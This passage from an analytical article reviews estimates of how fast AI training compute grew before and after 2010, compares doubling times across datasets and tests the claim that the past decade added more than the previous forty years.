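But Moravec's figure describes ordinary AI programs, and he named exceptions, including chess, petroleum exploration and intelligence gathering. One respondent, writing on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, questioned whether the largest machines available to any AI researcher had really been stuck at the same level. He or she also pointed out that many researchers had avoided problems such as speech and image recognition because they thought computers were too slow. The freeze may therefore partly reflect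 researchers' choice of problems. Chess doesn't settle whether training compute stalled, since the strongest chess programs relied mainly on searching through possible moves rather than on learning.

### How firm the baseline is

Some of the early estimates are poor measures of training compute. The first entry in Epoch AI's table is Theseus, a mechanical mouse that the mathematician Claude Shannon built in 1950 to learn its way through a maze. The table lists its training compute as 40 FLOP. Our World in Data also gives 40 as the number of data points and the number of parameters. The mouse stored its route in relay circuits, which did no floating-point arithmetic. For some other early systems, Epoch AI counts operations on whole numbers rather than floating-point operations, according to its explanation in the notes to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*.

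Researchers also revise their estimates. An older list from Visual Capitalist puts NetTalk's training compute at 81 billion FLOP, nearly three times Epoch AI's current figure. But no single such error has much effect on the long-run average. Leaving out Theseus, the most extreme point, changes the doubling time across the 62 systems from 20.5 months to 21.4.

The scatter between systems is a bigger problem. Four entries dated 2 December 1994 range from 8.1 × 10⁷ to 1.9 × 10¹³ FLOP, a factor of more than 200,000. A trend line through such data depends heavily on which systems are in the sample. Sevilla and colleagues got their interval of 17 to 29 months by refitting the line 1,000 times to random resamples of their 19 systems, each time multiplying every estimate by a random factor between a half and two. This method accounts for the scatter within their sample but can't correct for systems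 missing from it.

Those systems could matter, because the early models were included in the data for their influence, not their compute. About half of the pre-2010 entries in Epoch AI's table have no compute estimate. Record holders are especially easy to miss. Sevilla and colleagues' record-setting line ends at 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP in 2009, but the larger of the two language models from 2007 used over 4,000 times as much.

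For the comparison with the past decade, what counts is how much growth each doubling time implies over forty years:

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Orders of magnitude in forty years | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29.3 months | slow end of the 95% interval | 4.9 | 85,000× |
| 24 months | OpenAI | 6.0 | 1 million× |
| 21.3 months | best fit of Sevilla and colleagues | 6.8 | 6 million× |
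| 18 months | conclusion of the same paper | 8.0 | 110 million× |
| 17 months | fast end of the 95% interval | 8.5 | 320 million× |
| 15 months | Epoch AI's systems from 1975 to 2009 | 9.6 | 4 billion× |

The two ends of the interval differ by a factor of about 3,700. The estimate in the last row falls outside the interval because it leaves out the 1950s and 1960s. It comes from a line fitted to the 52 systems from 1975 onwards, which misses most of the flat stretch and shows compute doubling about every 15 months. This line covers most of the forty years before 2010, so it is arguably a better guide to that period than one that starts in 1952. Under the ratio reading, compute would have to double about every 3.7 months for a decade to match this growth, compared with every 5.3 months to match the best fit of Sevilla and colleagues.

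## Fast growth, 2010 to 2026

Since about 2010, training compute has doubled roughly every six months, more than three times as often as before. Published estimates of the doubling time range from 3.4 months to more than two years, depending on which models the analysts included and when their data ended.

### The largest runs

Most of the figures below come from Epoch AI's list of notable models since 2010. The figures for GPT-4 and later models are outside estimates, not numbers from the developers.

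| Model | Developer | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | University of Toronto | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | published design |
| AlphaGo Zero | DeepMind | October 2017 | about 1.5 × 10²³ (OpenAI) or 6.5 × 10²⁰ (Epoch AI) | published design; the totals probably differ over simulated games |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | published parameters and tokens |
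| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | second-hand reports about hardware |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | hardware details and benchmark scores |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | hardware, training time and company statements |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | outside estimate |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | outside estimate |
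| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | unofficial guess from likely hardware |

From AlexNet to Grok 4, training compute grew about a billion-fold in just under 13 years, doubling every 5.1 months. AlexNet is the usual starting point, although earlier models had used more compute. Another image network, published in July 2012, used 6.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and one of the 2007 language models used more than twice that.

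Estimates for recent models can still change a lot. Since mid-2025, Epoch AI has more than tripled its estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4.5 and lowered its estimate for Grok 3, shrinking the gap between them from a factor of 7 to a factor of 1.7.

The figure for Mythos 5 is much weaker than the rest. An independent analyst started from the hardware that a leading developer could plausibly have used for a single run by late 2025, the equivalent of 200,000 H100s. The analyst then assumed three months of training with 8-bit numbers, at 40% of peak speed:

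200,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.9 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

This uses no disclosed details of how Anthropic trained Mythos 5. With 16-bit numbers, the same chips would have done about half as much computation. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known.

### 2010 or 2012

People usually date the start of deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, to AlexNet in 2012. Sevilla and colleagues preferred 2010, because little about AlexNet was new. Researchers had trained image networks on graphics chips since at least 2006, and one group built networks with up to nine hidden layers in 2010, compared with AlexNet's eight. AlexNet won its image-recognition contest by a wide margin, but earlier deep networks had also beaten all their rivals at tasks such as recognising traffic signs. Speech researchers adopted deep learning between 2009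 and early 2012, before AlexNet.

The compute data show no sudden jump in 2010 or 2012, so they can't determine in which of those years the fast era began. The choice of year barely changes the estimated growth rate. Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 5.6 months with a 2010 start and 5.7 months with a 2012 start.

### Why OpenAI's estimate was too fast

In 2018, OpenAI published a doubling time of 3.4 months, which means more than a tenfold increase every year. If compute had kept growing at that pace from AlexNet until the release of Grok 4, the largest run would have used about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, or about 35,000 times as much as Grok 4 used.

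Growth in the compute used for the largest training runs slowed almost as soon as OpenAI published its post. In *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021), Alex Lyzhov added newer models to OpenAI's chart and found that this compute had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times between 2015 and 2018. GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. Staying on OpenAI's trend line would have required a model trained with about 100 times GPT-3's compute, which Lyzhov thought would cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion.

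Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.7 months using a larger sample than OpenAI's for nearly the same years, so OpenAI's small sample wasn't the main problem. For models from December 2017 to February 2022, they found a doubling time of 4.5 months. A single line fitted to the whole period doubles every 5.7 months, which is slower than either part. This can happen because the two shorter lines don't meet. The line for the earlier years ends at about 10²¹ FLOP, while the line for the later years starts at 5 × 10¹⁹, twenty times lower. A few very large models near the end of OpenAI's period had made its line steeper.

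AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, two of DeepMind's Go-playing programs from 2017, were the most extreme. Epoch AI treats them as outliers because most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data. In its newer list, Epoch AI puts AlphaGo Zero at only 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a two-hundredth of OpenAI's figure, probably because it no longer counts the simulated games. Compute doubled every 3.3 months between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero using OpenAI's figure, but every 5.8 months using Epoch AI's newer one, which is almost exactly the long-run pace.

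It isn't obvious which figure is right. A language model learns mostly from text people have already written, which took no compute to produce, whereas AlphaGo Zero had to generate its own data by playing games against itself. Modern reinforcement learning works in a similar way, and researchers who estimate its compute include the compute used to generate the model's answers. Counting those answers but not AlphaGo Zero's games would make later growth look faster than it was.

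AlphaGo doesn't fully explain the fast growth. In Epoch AI's list, Google's 2016 translation system, GNMT, used 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 14,000 times as much as AlexNet four years earlier, which is a doubling every 3.5 months. The GNMT figure is uncertain, because OpenAI's nearly identical estimate includes a factor of about 32 that was a guess at the extra data used to train the production system. But even a third of Epoch AI's figure would mean a doubling about every four months. Until 2016, the largest training runs probably did grow about as fast as OpenAI estimated.

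Growth then almost stopped. In the nearly three years after GNMT, the record in Epoch AI's list rose by only about a third, to 8.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. The stall that Lyzhov noticed therefore appears even with the low figure for AlphaGo Zero, though it starts and ends earlier. Several larger models followed in the autumn of 2019, and in May 2020 GPT-3 used 36 times as much compute as the record a year earlier. OpenAI had measured a real burst of growth, but it was a mistake to treat it as the normal pace.

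### One trend or two

Sevilla and colleagues explained the jump and the stall differently. In their account, a separate group of very large models split off from the rest in late 2015, beginning with the first version of AlphaGo. Training compute for ordinary models kept doubling every 5.7 months. Compute for the large models started two to three orders of magnitude higher but doubled only every 9.9 months. OpenAI had fitted one trend line to both groups just as the large models appeared, so the line was too steep.

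The main argument for treating the large models separately was their cost. By rough estimates, AlphaGo Zero cost $35 million and AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the video game StarCraft II, cost $12 million. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million. Companies seemed willing to pay far more for a few flagship projects than the earlier trend suggested.

Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the large models by eye, then chose a statistical threshold that would select them automatically. Other thresholds gave similar results, with doubling times for the large models between 10.3 and 11.6 months, but the researchers wrote that they weren't confident in the distinction between the large models and the rest. The large group contained only 16 models.

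Later models did not fit the trend line for large models well. The line stood at about 8 × 10²³ FLOP in early 2022. With a doubling every 9.9 months, it would have reached 2 × 10²⁴ by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out with about ten times as much training compute. The line was probably too flat because it began with the unusually large AlphaGo models. Epoch AI has since replaced this definition of the frontier with its top-ten rule.

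### The slowdown after 2018

Epoch AI revisited the question in 2024 with three times as many compute estimates. From 2010 to May 2024, compute grew 4.1× a year for notable models (90% interval 3.7× to 4.6×) and 5.3× a year for frontier models (4.9× to 5.7×). Defining the frontier as anything from the single largest model to the top twenty made little difference to that rate.

A steady growth rate fits the notable models about as well as anything more complicated, but it doesn't fit the frontier models, whose growth slowed. Epoch AI compared a straight line on a logarithmic chart with a line that bends once, using a standard score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra complexity. For frontier models, the bent line scored better in all 1,000 random resamples of the data. The bend falls around the start of 2018, though the data would also allow late 2016 or mid-2019. The slowdown remains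 when Epoch AI leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero.

How much growth slowed is less certain. It depends on whether the AlphaGo models are in the data, and also on whether the line may jump to a new level at the break as well as change its slope:

| Fit to frontier models | Growth after the break | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bend only, without the two AlphaGo models | 4.2× a year | 3.6× to 4.9× |
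| Bend only, with them | 3.3× a year | 2.8× to 4.1× |
| Jump allowed, without them | 4.8× a year | 3.8× to 6.0× |
| Jump allowed, with them | 4.4× a year | 3.7× to 5.3× |

Epoch AI prefers an estimate of 4.2× a year. The 3.3× figure is hard to defend as a description of recent growth, because two game-playing programs from 2017 raise the start of the later trend line and so make it less steep. If the compute used to simulate games is excluded, those two programs aren't outliers. The range in the table is still wide enough to matter, because over ten years, growth of 4.8× a year gives more than 40 times as much compute as growth of 3.3×.

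Nobody has firmly established why growth slowed. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that before 2018 researchers were catching up with existing hardware. Their experiments had been small compared with what the available machines could do, so once deep learning worked, they could scale up quickly by adding graphics chips. Runs beyond about 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters, which take longer to build. The record runs fit this explanation fairly well, since GNMT came close to that level in 2016 and the record then barely moved until 2019.

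Sevilla and colleagues had suggested other causes, including budget limits, the difficulty of splitting one model across many chips, and large models that companies never disclosed. They also pointed to the global chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, when graphics chips in Germany and Austria sold for up to three times their list price. The shortage may have held back some later runs, but it came too late to explain a break around 2018.

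Epoch AI tested whether growth of 4× to 5× a year described the frontier well by projecting forward from GPT-3. The projections were 1–3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 4–8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Gemini Ultra (December 2023), and Epoch AI's estimates for both models fall within these ranges. The test was partly circular, because the growth rate came from data that included both models. The data available when GPT-3 came out would have supported rates from 3.2× a year (for notable models) to 6.9× (for frontier models), which would have put the projection for Gemini Ultra between about 2 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

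Grok 4 is a fairer test, because it came out more than a year after Epoch AI's data ended. The same projection gives between 4 × 10²⁶ and 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP for July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, near the bottom of that range.

### Language models catch up

Between June 2017, when the transformer appeared, and May 2024, training compute for notable language models grew 9.5× a year, which means it doubled every 3.7 months. This was much faster than for other models. The rate is close to OpenAI's old figure, but it has a different cause. Language models grew this fast because most of them had been small by the standards of the field. The original transformer used about a nine-hundredth of GNMT's compute, though both were translation systems.

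OpenAI's own models show how quickly the gap closed:

| Step | Time between releases | Increase in compute | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 to GPT-3 | 24 months | about 17,000× | 1.7 months |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 34 months | 68× | 5.5 months |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 23 months | 10× | 7 months |

A field can grow by catching up with the largest training runs only while its own runs are small. GPT-1 used 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in June 2018, when the record was already several hundred times higher, so OpenAI could scale up a long way on hardware that other projects had shown to work. After GPT-3 set the record, further growth depended on larger clusters and budgets.

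Epoch AI found the same slowdown across the ten largest language models at any given time. Growth slowed to about 5× a year around mid-2020 (range April 2019 to December 2021). The interval on that rate is 3.1× to 7.3×, so growth may have slowed less than the central figure suggests, but it almost certainly did slow.

Sevilla and colleagues estimate that from 2009 to 2022, training compute doubled every 6.0 months for image models and every 4.8 months for language models. Game-playing programs had no clear trend. The best estimate was a doubling every 4.5 months, but the interval was wide enough to include a decline in compute. Some games need far more compute than others, and only a few companies spent heavily on them.

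Since 2020, almost all frontier models have been language models, including models that also handle images or sound. Analysts therefore usually estimate the frontier's current growth rate from language models alone.

Individual companies have roughly kept pace with the field. Up to May 2024, the training compute of the largest models from OpenAI and from Google DeepMind each grew about 5× a year, and Meta's grew about 7×. These rates are rough because there are so few models per company, and OpenAI's could have been anywhere from 3× to 10×.

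### From GPT-4.5 to GPT-5

Until 2025, each whole-numbered GPT model used around 100 times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, broke this pattern. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), it very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, both in pre-training and in the final training run as a whole.

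One reason was a shortage of chips. Another hundredfold step would have taken GPT-5 to roughly 10²⁷ FLOP. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that a run that size would need at least 200,000 graphics chips for about three months, and probably more. He told the AI news publication Transformer, for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that OpenAI had around 500,000 at the start of 2025. By one estimate, 44% of the company's compute went to serving users. It also needed chips for experiments, so tying up half of them for one run would have been, in You's words, "pretty irresponsible".

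OpenAI had also found a way to improve its models with less compute. In September 2024 it released the first of its reasoning models, which learn during post-training to work through a problem in steps before they answer. Until then, most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. With the new methods, tripling post-training compute improved a model at least as much as tripling pre-training compute. Epoch AI estimates that a developer could cut pre-training compute about tenfold and get the same performance.

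In Epoch AI's illustration, a model like GPT-4.5 costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With reasoning methods, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training would give similar results. The tenfold saving in pre-training is a rough estimate based on limited data, and it varies between benchmarks, but even a much smaller saving would have appealed to a company short of chips.

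In principle, OpenAI could have made an even better model by applying the same methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Experiments take longer and cost more on a large model, and reasoning training needs specially prepared problems, which take time to make. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming, and people had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since late 2023. GPT-4.5 had been a disappointment, and You believes that OpenAI considered it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

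This account is plausible, but it comes from outsiders and mostly from one organisation. Transformer's article relies heavily on Epoch AI's analysis, and its author helped to copy-edit that analysis, so it adds little independent support. OpenAI's total use of compute didn't fall. Its spending on compute for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Training compute measures only the final run, which became a smaller part of the work.

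GPT-5 wasn't a complete exception, either. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing models used less than three times GPT-4's compute, according to Epoch AI. The largest runs kept growing, but the models with the most compute were no longer clearly the best. For instance, Grok 4 used more compute than any other known model, yet reviewers didn't find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

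Epoch AI expected the focus on post-training to be brief. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at a hundredth of pre-training compute catches up in eight months, and any further increase is then as expensive as a larger pre-training run. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. You was more cautious about the timing and didn't expect a new pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027.

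If the unofficial figure for Mythos 5 is right, Anthropic reached that scale about a year early. The analyst who produced the figure thought OpenAI's GPT-5.5 might have reached a similar size. Both guesses are based mainly on how much hardware the companies probably had, so they are better evidence that a training run that large had become possible than that one took place.

### The current rate

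Epoch AI's dashboard of November 2026 still shows training compute for the top five language models growing 5× a year since 2020. Epoch AI published a 90% interval of 4× to 6× a year with this trend, which corresponds to doubling times between about 4.6 and 6 months.

Compute for the single largest run has grown more slowly. It grew about 1,600-fold from GPT-3 to Grok 4, or 4.2× a year for just over five years. GPT-3 used far more compute than other language models when it came out, so the rest of the top five had to grow faster to catch up. Both rates are accurate, but over ten years, growth of 5× a year gives nearly six times as much compute as growth of 4.2×.

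The newer list mentioned above gives a slightly higher growth rate for notable models as a whole than the 2024 analysis. A trend fitted to its 428 models, which run to September 2025, grows 4.7× a year (interval 4.3× to 5.2×), while the headline on the same page gives 4.4×. Both figures are consistent with steady growth since 2010 and don't suggest a slowdown among ordinary notable models.

Growth at the frontier in 2026 is harder to determine. Epoch AI puts total growth among the top five since 2020 at about 10,000-fold. At 5× a year, growth of that size takes 5.7 years, so a trend starting in early 2020 would reach it in late 2025. The November 2026 figure may therefore reflect few models from 2026.

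If the largest run had kept growing 5× a year after Grok 4, it would have reached about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by November 2026, or 3 × 10²⁷ at 4× a year. The estimate for Mythos 5 is less than half the lower figure. Either a developer has trained a considerably larger model whose compute outsiders cannot estimate, or the largest runs have fallen behind the trend since mid-2025.

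## Ten years set against forty

Testing the claim for single training runs mostly means multiplying annual growth rates by the number of years. The main fits of Sevilla and colleagues give a doubling time of 21.3 months before 2010 (0.170 orders of magnitude a year) and 5.7 months since then (0.634 orders of magnitude a year).

### More added, and at a faster pace

In absolute terms, the claim is true. At the faster rate, compute grows 2.2 million-fold in ten years, so the decade from 2010 to 2020 added about 2.2 million times as much compute as the forty years before it. But the claim would also have been true in 2010. At the slower rate, compute grew 50-fold from 2000 to 2010, so that decade added 49 times as much as the previous forty years.

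The same holds for individual systems. In Epoch AI's table, the largest training run rose from 1.5 × 10¹² FLOP at the end of 1990 to 6.3 × 10¹⁵ at the end of 2000. The 1990s, well before deep learning, therefore added about 4,000 times as much as the previous forty years. The 1970s are an exception. They added nothing, because a perceptron from 1960 remained the largest run until 1987.

Growth also sped up. The doubling time fell from 21.3 months to 5.7, so ten years at the new pace produce as much growth as 37 years at the old one. Even with the shortest plausible doubling time for the slow era (17 months) and the longest for the years since 2012 (6.7 months), compute has grown 2.5 times as fast as before.

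### Multiples from 2010 to 2020

The ratio reading comes closest to being true for the decade from 2010 to 2020, which starts just as growth sped up. Compute grew by 10 × 0.634 = 6.3 orders of magnitude in those ten years and by 40 × 0.170 = 6.8 in the forty before, so the claim fails by a factor of only about 2.8.

That is too close to settle the claim, because the result depends on how the gap between the two fitted lines is counted. The slow line ends at about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP in 2010, and the line for all models since then starts at about 10¹⁵, five times higher. If this gap counts as growth in the last decade, compute grew by 7.0 orders of magnitude in that decade and 6.8 in the earlier period, so the claim holds. If it counts as growth in the earlier period, the figures are 6.3 and 7.5, and the claim fails.

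The choice of models matters more. Epoch AI's rate for frontier models, 5.3× a year, gives 7.2 orders of magnitude in ten years. Sevilla and colleagues found that the compute used by record-setting models before 2010 doubled every 19.9 months, which gives 7.3 orders of magnitude over forty years, so growth in the two periods is nearly equal. This is a fairer comparison than setting the frontier rate against the earlier period's 6.8, which is based on ordinary notable models rather than the largest ones.

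All of these fast rates also draw on models from after 2020. The best evidence for 2010 to June 2020 alone is Epoch AI's estimate that compute grew 3.2× a year for notable models and 6.9× for frontier models. At those rates, notable models gained 5.1 orders of magnitude over the decade, against 6.8 over the previous forty years, so the claim fails for them by a factor of about 50. Frontier models gained 8.4 against 7.3, so it holds for them by a factor of about 13. The slow era's growth rate is uncertain enough to reverse both results.

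### Why the claim once looked safe

At OpenAI's older doubling times of 3.4 months for the past decade and two years for the period before it, training compute would have grown by 10.6 orders of magnitude in the past ten years and 6.0 in the previous forty. If the claim that compute grew more in the past decade than in the previous forty years began as a summary of OpenAI's figures, it was a fair one.

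But OpenAI had observed that pace for little more than five years. The 300,000-fold increase over that period is 5.5 orders of magnitude, less than forty years of doubling every two years would produce. The claim could come true only if that pace continued, but growth at the frontier slowed. Ten years after AlexNet, the largest model in Epoch AI's list was Google's Minerva, at 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Training compute grew by 6.8 orders of magnitude from AlexNet to Minerva. That is more than OpenAI's figure of 6.0 for the earlier forty years, but equal to the 6.8 that a 21.3-month doubling time gives over the same period.

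### Multiples from 2016 to 2026

Anyone who says "the last ten years" today means 2016 to 2026, and for that decade the ratio reading fails clearly. Growth of 4.2× a year, Epoch AI's preferred estimate for frontier models since 2018, gives 6.2 orders of magnitude in ten years. The 5× a year on Epoch AI's dashboard gives 7.0, although that rate describes only the years since 2020. The forty years before 2016 consist of 34 slow years and six fast ones:

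34 × 0.170 + 6 × 0.634 = 5.8 + 3.8 = 9.6 orders of magnitude.

Growth in training compute over the last ten years falls short of growth over the previous forty by a factor of 400 to 2,000. The years 2010 to 2016 account for 40% of the growth in the earlier period, and all of that 40% now counts against the claim.

The claim that training compute grew more in the past decade than in the previous forty years also fails under other reasonable assumptions. With a two-year doubling time before 2010, the forty-year growth drops to 8.9 orders of magnitude. If the fast era began in 2012 rather than 2010, it drops to 8.6. The claim holds only if compute grew at the slowest plausible rates before 2010 (doubling every 29 months) and from 2010 to 2016 (every 8.5 months), and has grown 5× a year since then. Growth is then 7.0 orders of magnitude for the past decade and 6.7 for the previous forty years.

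A little algebra shows how quickly the test gets harder. Suppose growth switched in 2010 from one steady pace to another that was *r* times as fast, and that the last ten years end *t* years after 2010, with *t* between 10 and 20. The earlier window then has 50 − *t* slow years and *t* − 10 fast ones. Counting growth in slow years, the claim is true only if

10*r* > (50 − *t*) + (*t* − 10)*r*, or *r* > (50 − *t*) ÷ (20 − *t*).

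| Last ten years end in | How many times as fast growth must be | Doubling time needed since 2010, if it was 21.3 months before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4 | 5.3 months |
| 2022 | 4.75 | 4.5 months |
| 2024 | 6 | 3.6 months |
| 2026 | 8.5 | 2.5 months |
| 2028 | 16 | 1.3 months |
| 2030 | no speed is enough | none |

The estimated ratio is 3.7, which is slightly too low even for 2020. From 2030 on, the earlier forty years will include a full decade of fast growth, so growth over the most recent ten years can't exceed growth over those forty unless it speeds up again.

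There is little sign that the growth rate of training compute kept rising between 2010 and May 2024. Epoch AI tested whether a curve with a continually rising growth rate fits the data from that period better than steady exponential growth. It did in 24% of random resamples for notable models and in none for frontier models.

### Record holders instead of fitted lines

The same test works without any fitted lines, using the largest known training run at each date. Sevilla and colleagues warn that outliers tend to dominate trends in record-setting models, so this is a check on the fits rather than a replacement for them. The record holders at the end of each year, from Epoch AI's table, are:

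| End of | Record holder | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 and 1976 | perceptron of 1960 | 7.2 × 10⁸ |
| 2010 | language model of 2007 | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| 2016 | GNMT | 6.6 × 10²¹ |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| 2026 | Grok 4 (largest known) | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |

The record for training compute rose by 9.3 orders of magnitude between 1970 and 2010, and by 5.3 between 2010 and 2020. Contrary to the claim, it grew far less in the decade than in the previous forty years, even though the fitted lines give nearly equal growth for the two periods.

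The 2010 record decides this result, because a higher figure for that year both raises the forty-year growth and lowers the ten-year growth. The break-even point is the geometric mean of the records in 1970 and 2020:

√(7.2 × 10⁸ × 3.1 × 10²³) ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

The claim is true only if the record in 2010 was below that. The 2007 language model is more than 90 times above it.

There is a case for leaving out that model and the other large language model from the same month, because neither was a neural network. The record at the end of 2010 would then be a neural language model from Johns Hopkins University, at 5.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. That is still above the break-even point, so the claim fails, with growth of 6.8 orders of magnitude in the decade against 7.9 in the previous forty years. Moving the window six months earlier, to run from mid-2010 to mid-2020, reverses the result. The Johns Hopkins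 model came out in September 2010, so the starting record becomes a University of Montreal language model from 2000, at 6.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, and the claim passes, with 7.7 orders of magnitude against 6.9.

No such adjustment makes growth from 2016 to 2026 match that of the previous forty years. The record rose by 13.0 orders of magnitude in the forty years to 2016 and by 4.9 in the ten years since, or 5.3 with the unofficial estimate for Mythos 5. For the two periods to have equal growth, the 2016 record would have to be 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The language model of 2007 had already used more than twice that amount, and GNMT used about 11,000 times that amount.

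The past decade's growth in training compute is about eight orders of magnitude short of the previous forty years' growth. Errors in the estimates can't account for this gap, since even Epoch AI's least certain figures have a margin of only about 1.5 orders of magnitude. An undisclosed model couldn't plausibly close it either, because its training run would have to be about 100 million times the size of Grok 4's.

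The record for training compute also weakens the case that growth was much faster in the last decade. The record doubled every 11 months on average from 1976 to 2016 and every 7.4 months after that, which is only about 1.5 times as fast. GNMT and the other very large runs of 2016 came at the end of an unusually fast burst, all of which counts toward the earlier period.

### The results together

In the table, OOM stands for "orders of magnitude". The pace column gives growth per year over the past ten years relative to growth per year over the previous forty.

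| Windows | Basis | OOM in the ten | OOM in the forty | More added? | Faster pace? | Larger multiple? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2020 against 1970–2010 | main fits of Sevilla and colleagues | 6.3 | 6.8 | yes | yes, 3.7× | no, narrowly |
| same | notable models, fast rate from data to mid-2020 | 5.1 | 6.8 | yes | yes, 3.0× | no |
| same | frontier models, fast rate from data to 2024 | 7.2 | 7.3 | yes | yes, 4.0× | tie |
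| same | frontier models, fast rate from data to mid-2020 | 8.4 | 7.3 | yes | yes, 4.6× | yes |
| same | record holders | 5.3 | 9.3 | yes | yes, 2.3× | no |
| same | record holders without the 2007 models | 6.8 | 7.9 | yes | yes, 3.4× | no |
| 2012–2022 against 1972–2012 | OpenAI's older rates, extrapolated | 10.6 | 6.0 | yes | yes, 7.1× | yes, but the pace didn't last |
| 2016–2026 against 1976–2016 | fitted rates | 6.2–7.0 | 9.6 | yes | yes, 2.6–2.9× | no |
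| same | record holders | 4.9–5.3 | 13.0 | yes | yes, 1.5–1.6× | no |

### A better wording

One could object that this takes a figure of speech too literally. People who say that compute grew more in ten years than in the previous forty mean that the pace changed, and they are right.

Saying that training compute grew more in the past ten years than in the previous forty is a poor way to show that growth sped up. If "more" refers to the absolute increase, the claim would be true even if the growth rate hadn't changed in 2010. If it refers to the ratio of final to initial compute, the answer depends on the year. For frontier models, the claim was arguably true in 2020 and is clearly false in 2026, even though their training compute has grown severalfold each year. The comparison also doesn't give the old growth rate or the new one.

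A small change fixes most of this:

Since about 2010, the compute used to train notable AI models has doubled about every six months, compared with about every 21 months before then. At the old pace, the last ten years' growth would have taken nearly forty years.

This wording keeps both numbers, but the forty years are now the time the same growth would have taken at the earlier, slower pace, not an actual historical period. The fast years before 2016 therefore no longer weaken the comparison, which stays true as long as the current pace holds. Epoch AI's growth rates for notable models since 2010, 4.4× to 4.7× a year, give 38 to 40 years. Uncertainty in the slow era's doubling time widens that range to about 30 to 55 years. The wording should not be applied to the single largest training run, whose known growth since 2016 would have taken about 27 years at the pace of earlier records.

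Carl Shulman said in 2023 that a little more than half of the orders of magnitude of growth since 1952 came before 2010. The fitted rates also support this, giving 9.8 orders of magnitude for the 58 years to 2010 and 8.2 for the 13 years after. If the fast rate has continued, the 16 years since 2010 have added about 10.1 orders of magnitude, roughly half of the total since 1952.

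## Why training runs grew

Faster chips account for only about a quarter of the growth in frontier training compute since 2018. Most of the rest came from developers using more chips in each run and running them for longer, both of which cost money.

A training run's compute is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, the training time and utilisation. If each of these grows by a constant multiple every year, compute grows by the product of the four multiples.

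### How much each factor contributed

Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each of the first three factors for frontier models.

| Factor | Growth a year | 80% range | Orders of magnitude a year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50× to 1.91× | 0.228 | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37× to 1.71× | 0.185 | 33% |
| Speed per chip | 1.41× | 1.36× to 1.48× | 0.149 | 27% |
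| Product | 3.65× | | 0.562 | |

Each factor's share is the logarithm of its yearly multiple divided by the sum of all the factors' logarithms. The multiples combine by multiplication and their product has no natural split into percentages, so the calculation uses their logarithms, which add. For the number of chips, the share is 0.228 ÷ 0.562, or 41%.

The product is lower than the 4.17× a year that Epoch AI calculates directly from the compute figures. Epoch AI attributes the difference to missing data, because it knows the hardware for some models and the training time for others. For models with all three figures, the product grew 4.27× a year.

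Utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that training achieves, probably contributed little to the growth. Epoch AI has estimates for only 22 of the models. Among these, utilisation rose about 1.1× a year (90% interval 1.0× to 1.2×), which would account for about 7% of the growth. It also can't exceed 100%.

The other shares are less exact than they look in the table. The number of chips accounts for 48% of the growth if the analysis covers the five largest models instead of the ten largest. Chip speed grows 1.6× a year if the data start in 2017 instead of 2018.

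Growth of 1.41× a year means doubling every two years, the pace of Moore's law. If developers had kept using the same number of chips for the same length of time, training compute would have grown about as fast as it did before 2010. At the rates in the table, faster chips multiply compute by 8 over six years, while larger and longer runs multiply it by about 300.

### Faster chips

Graphics chips apply the same short calculation to many pixels at once, which also makes them suitable for neural networks. After researchers adopted these chips, designers began adapting them to neural networks. Nvidia added tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers in one step, and Google built its own chips, called TPUs, around the same operation.

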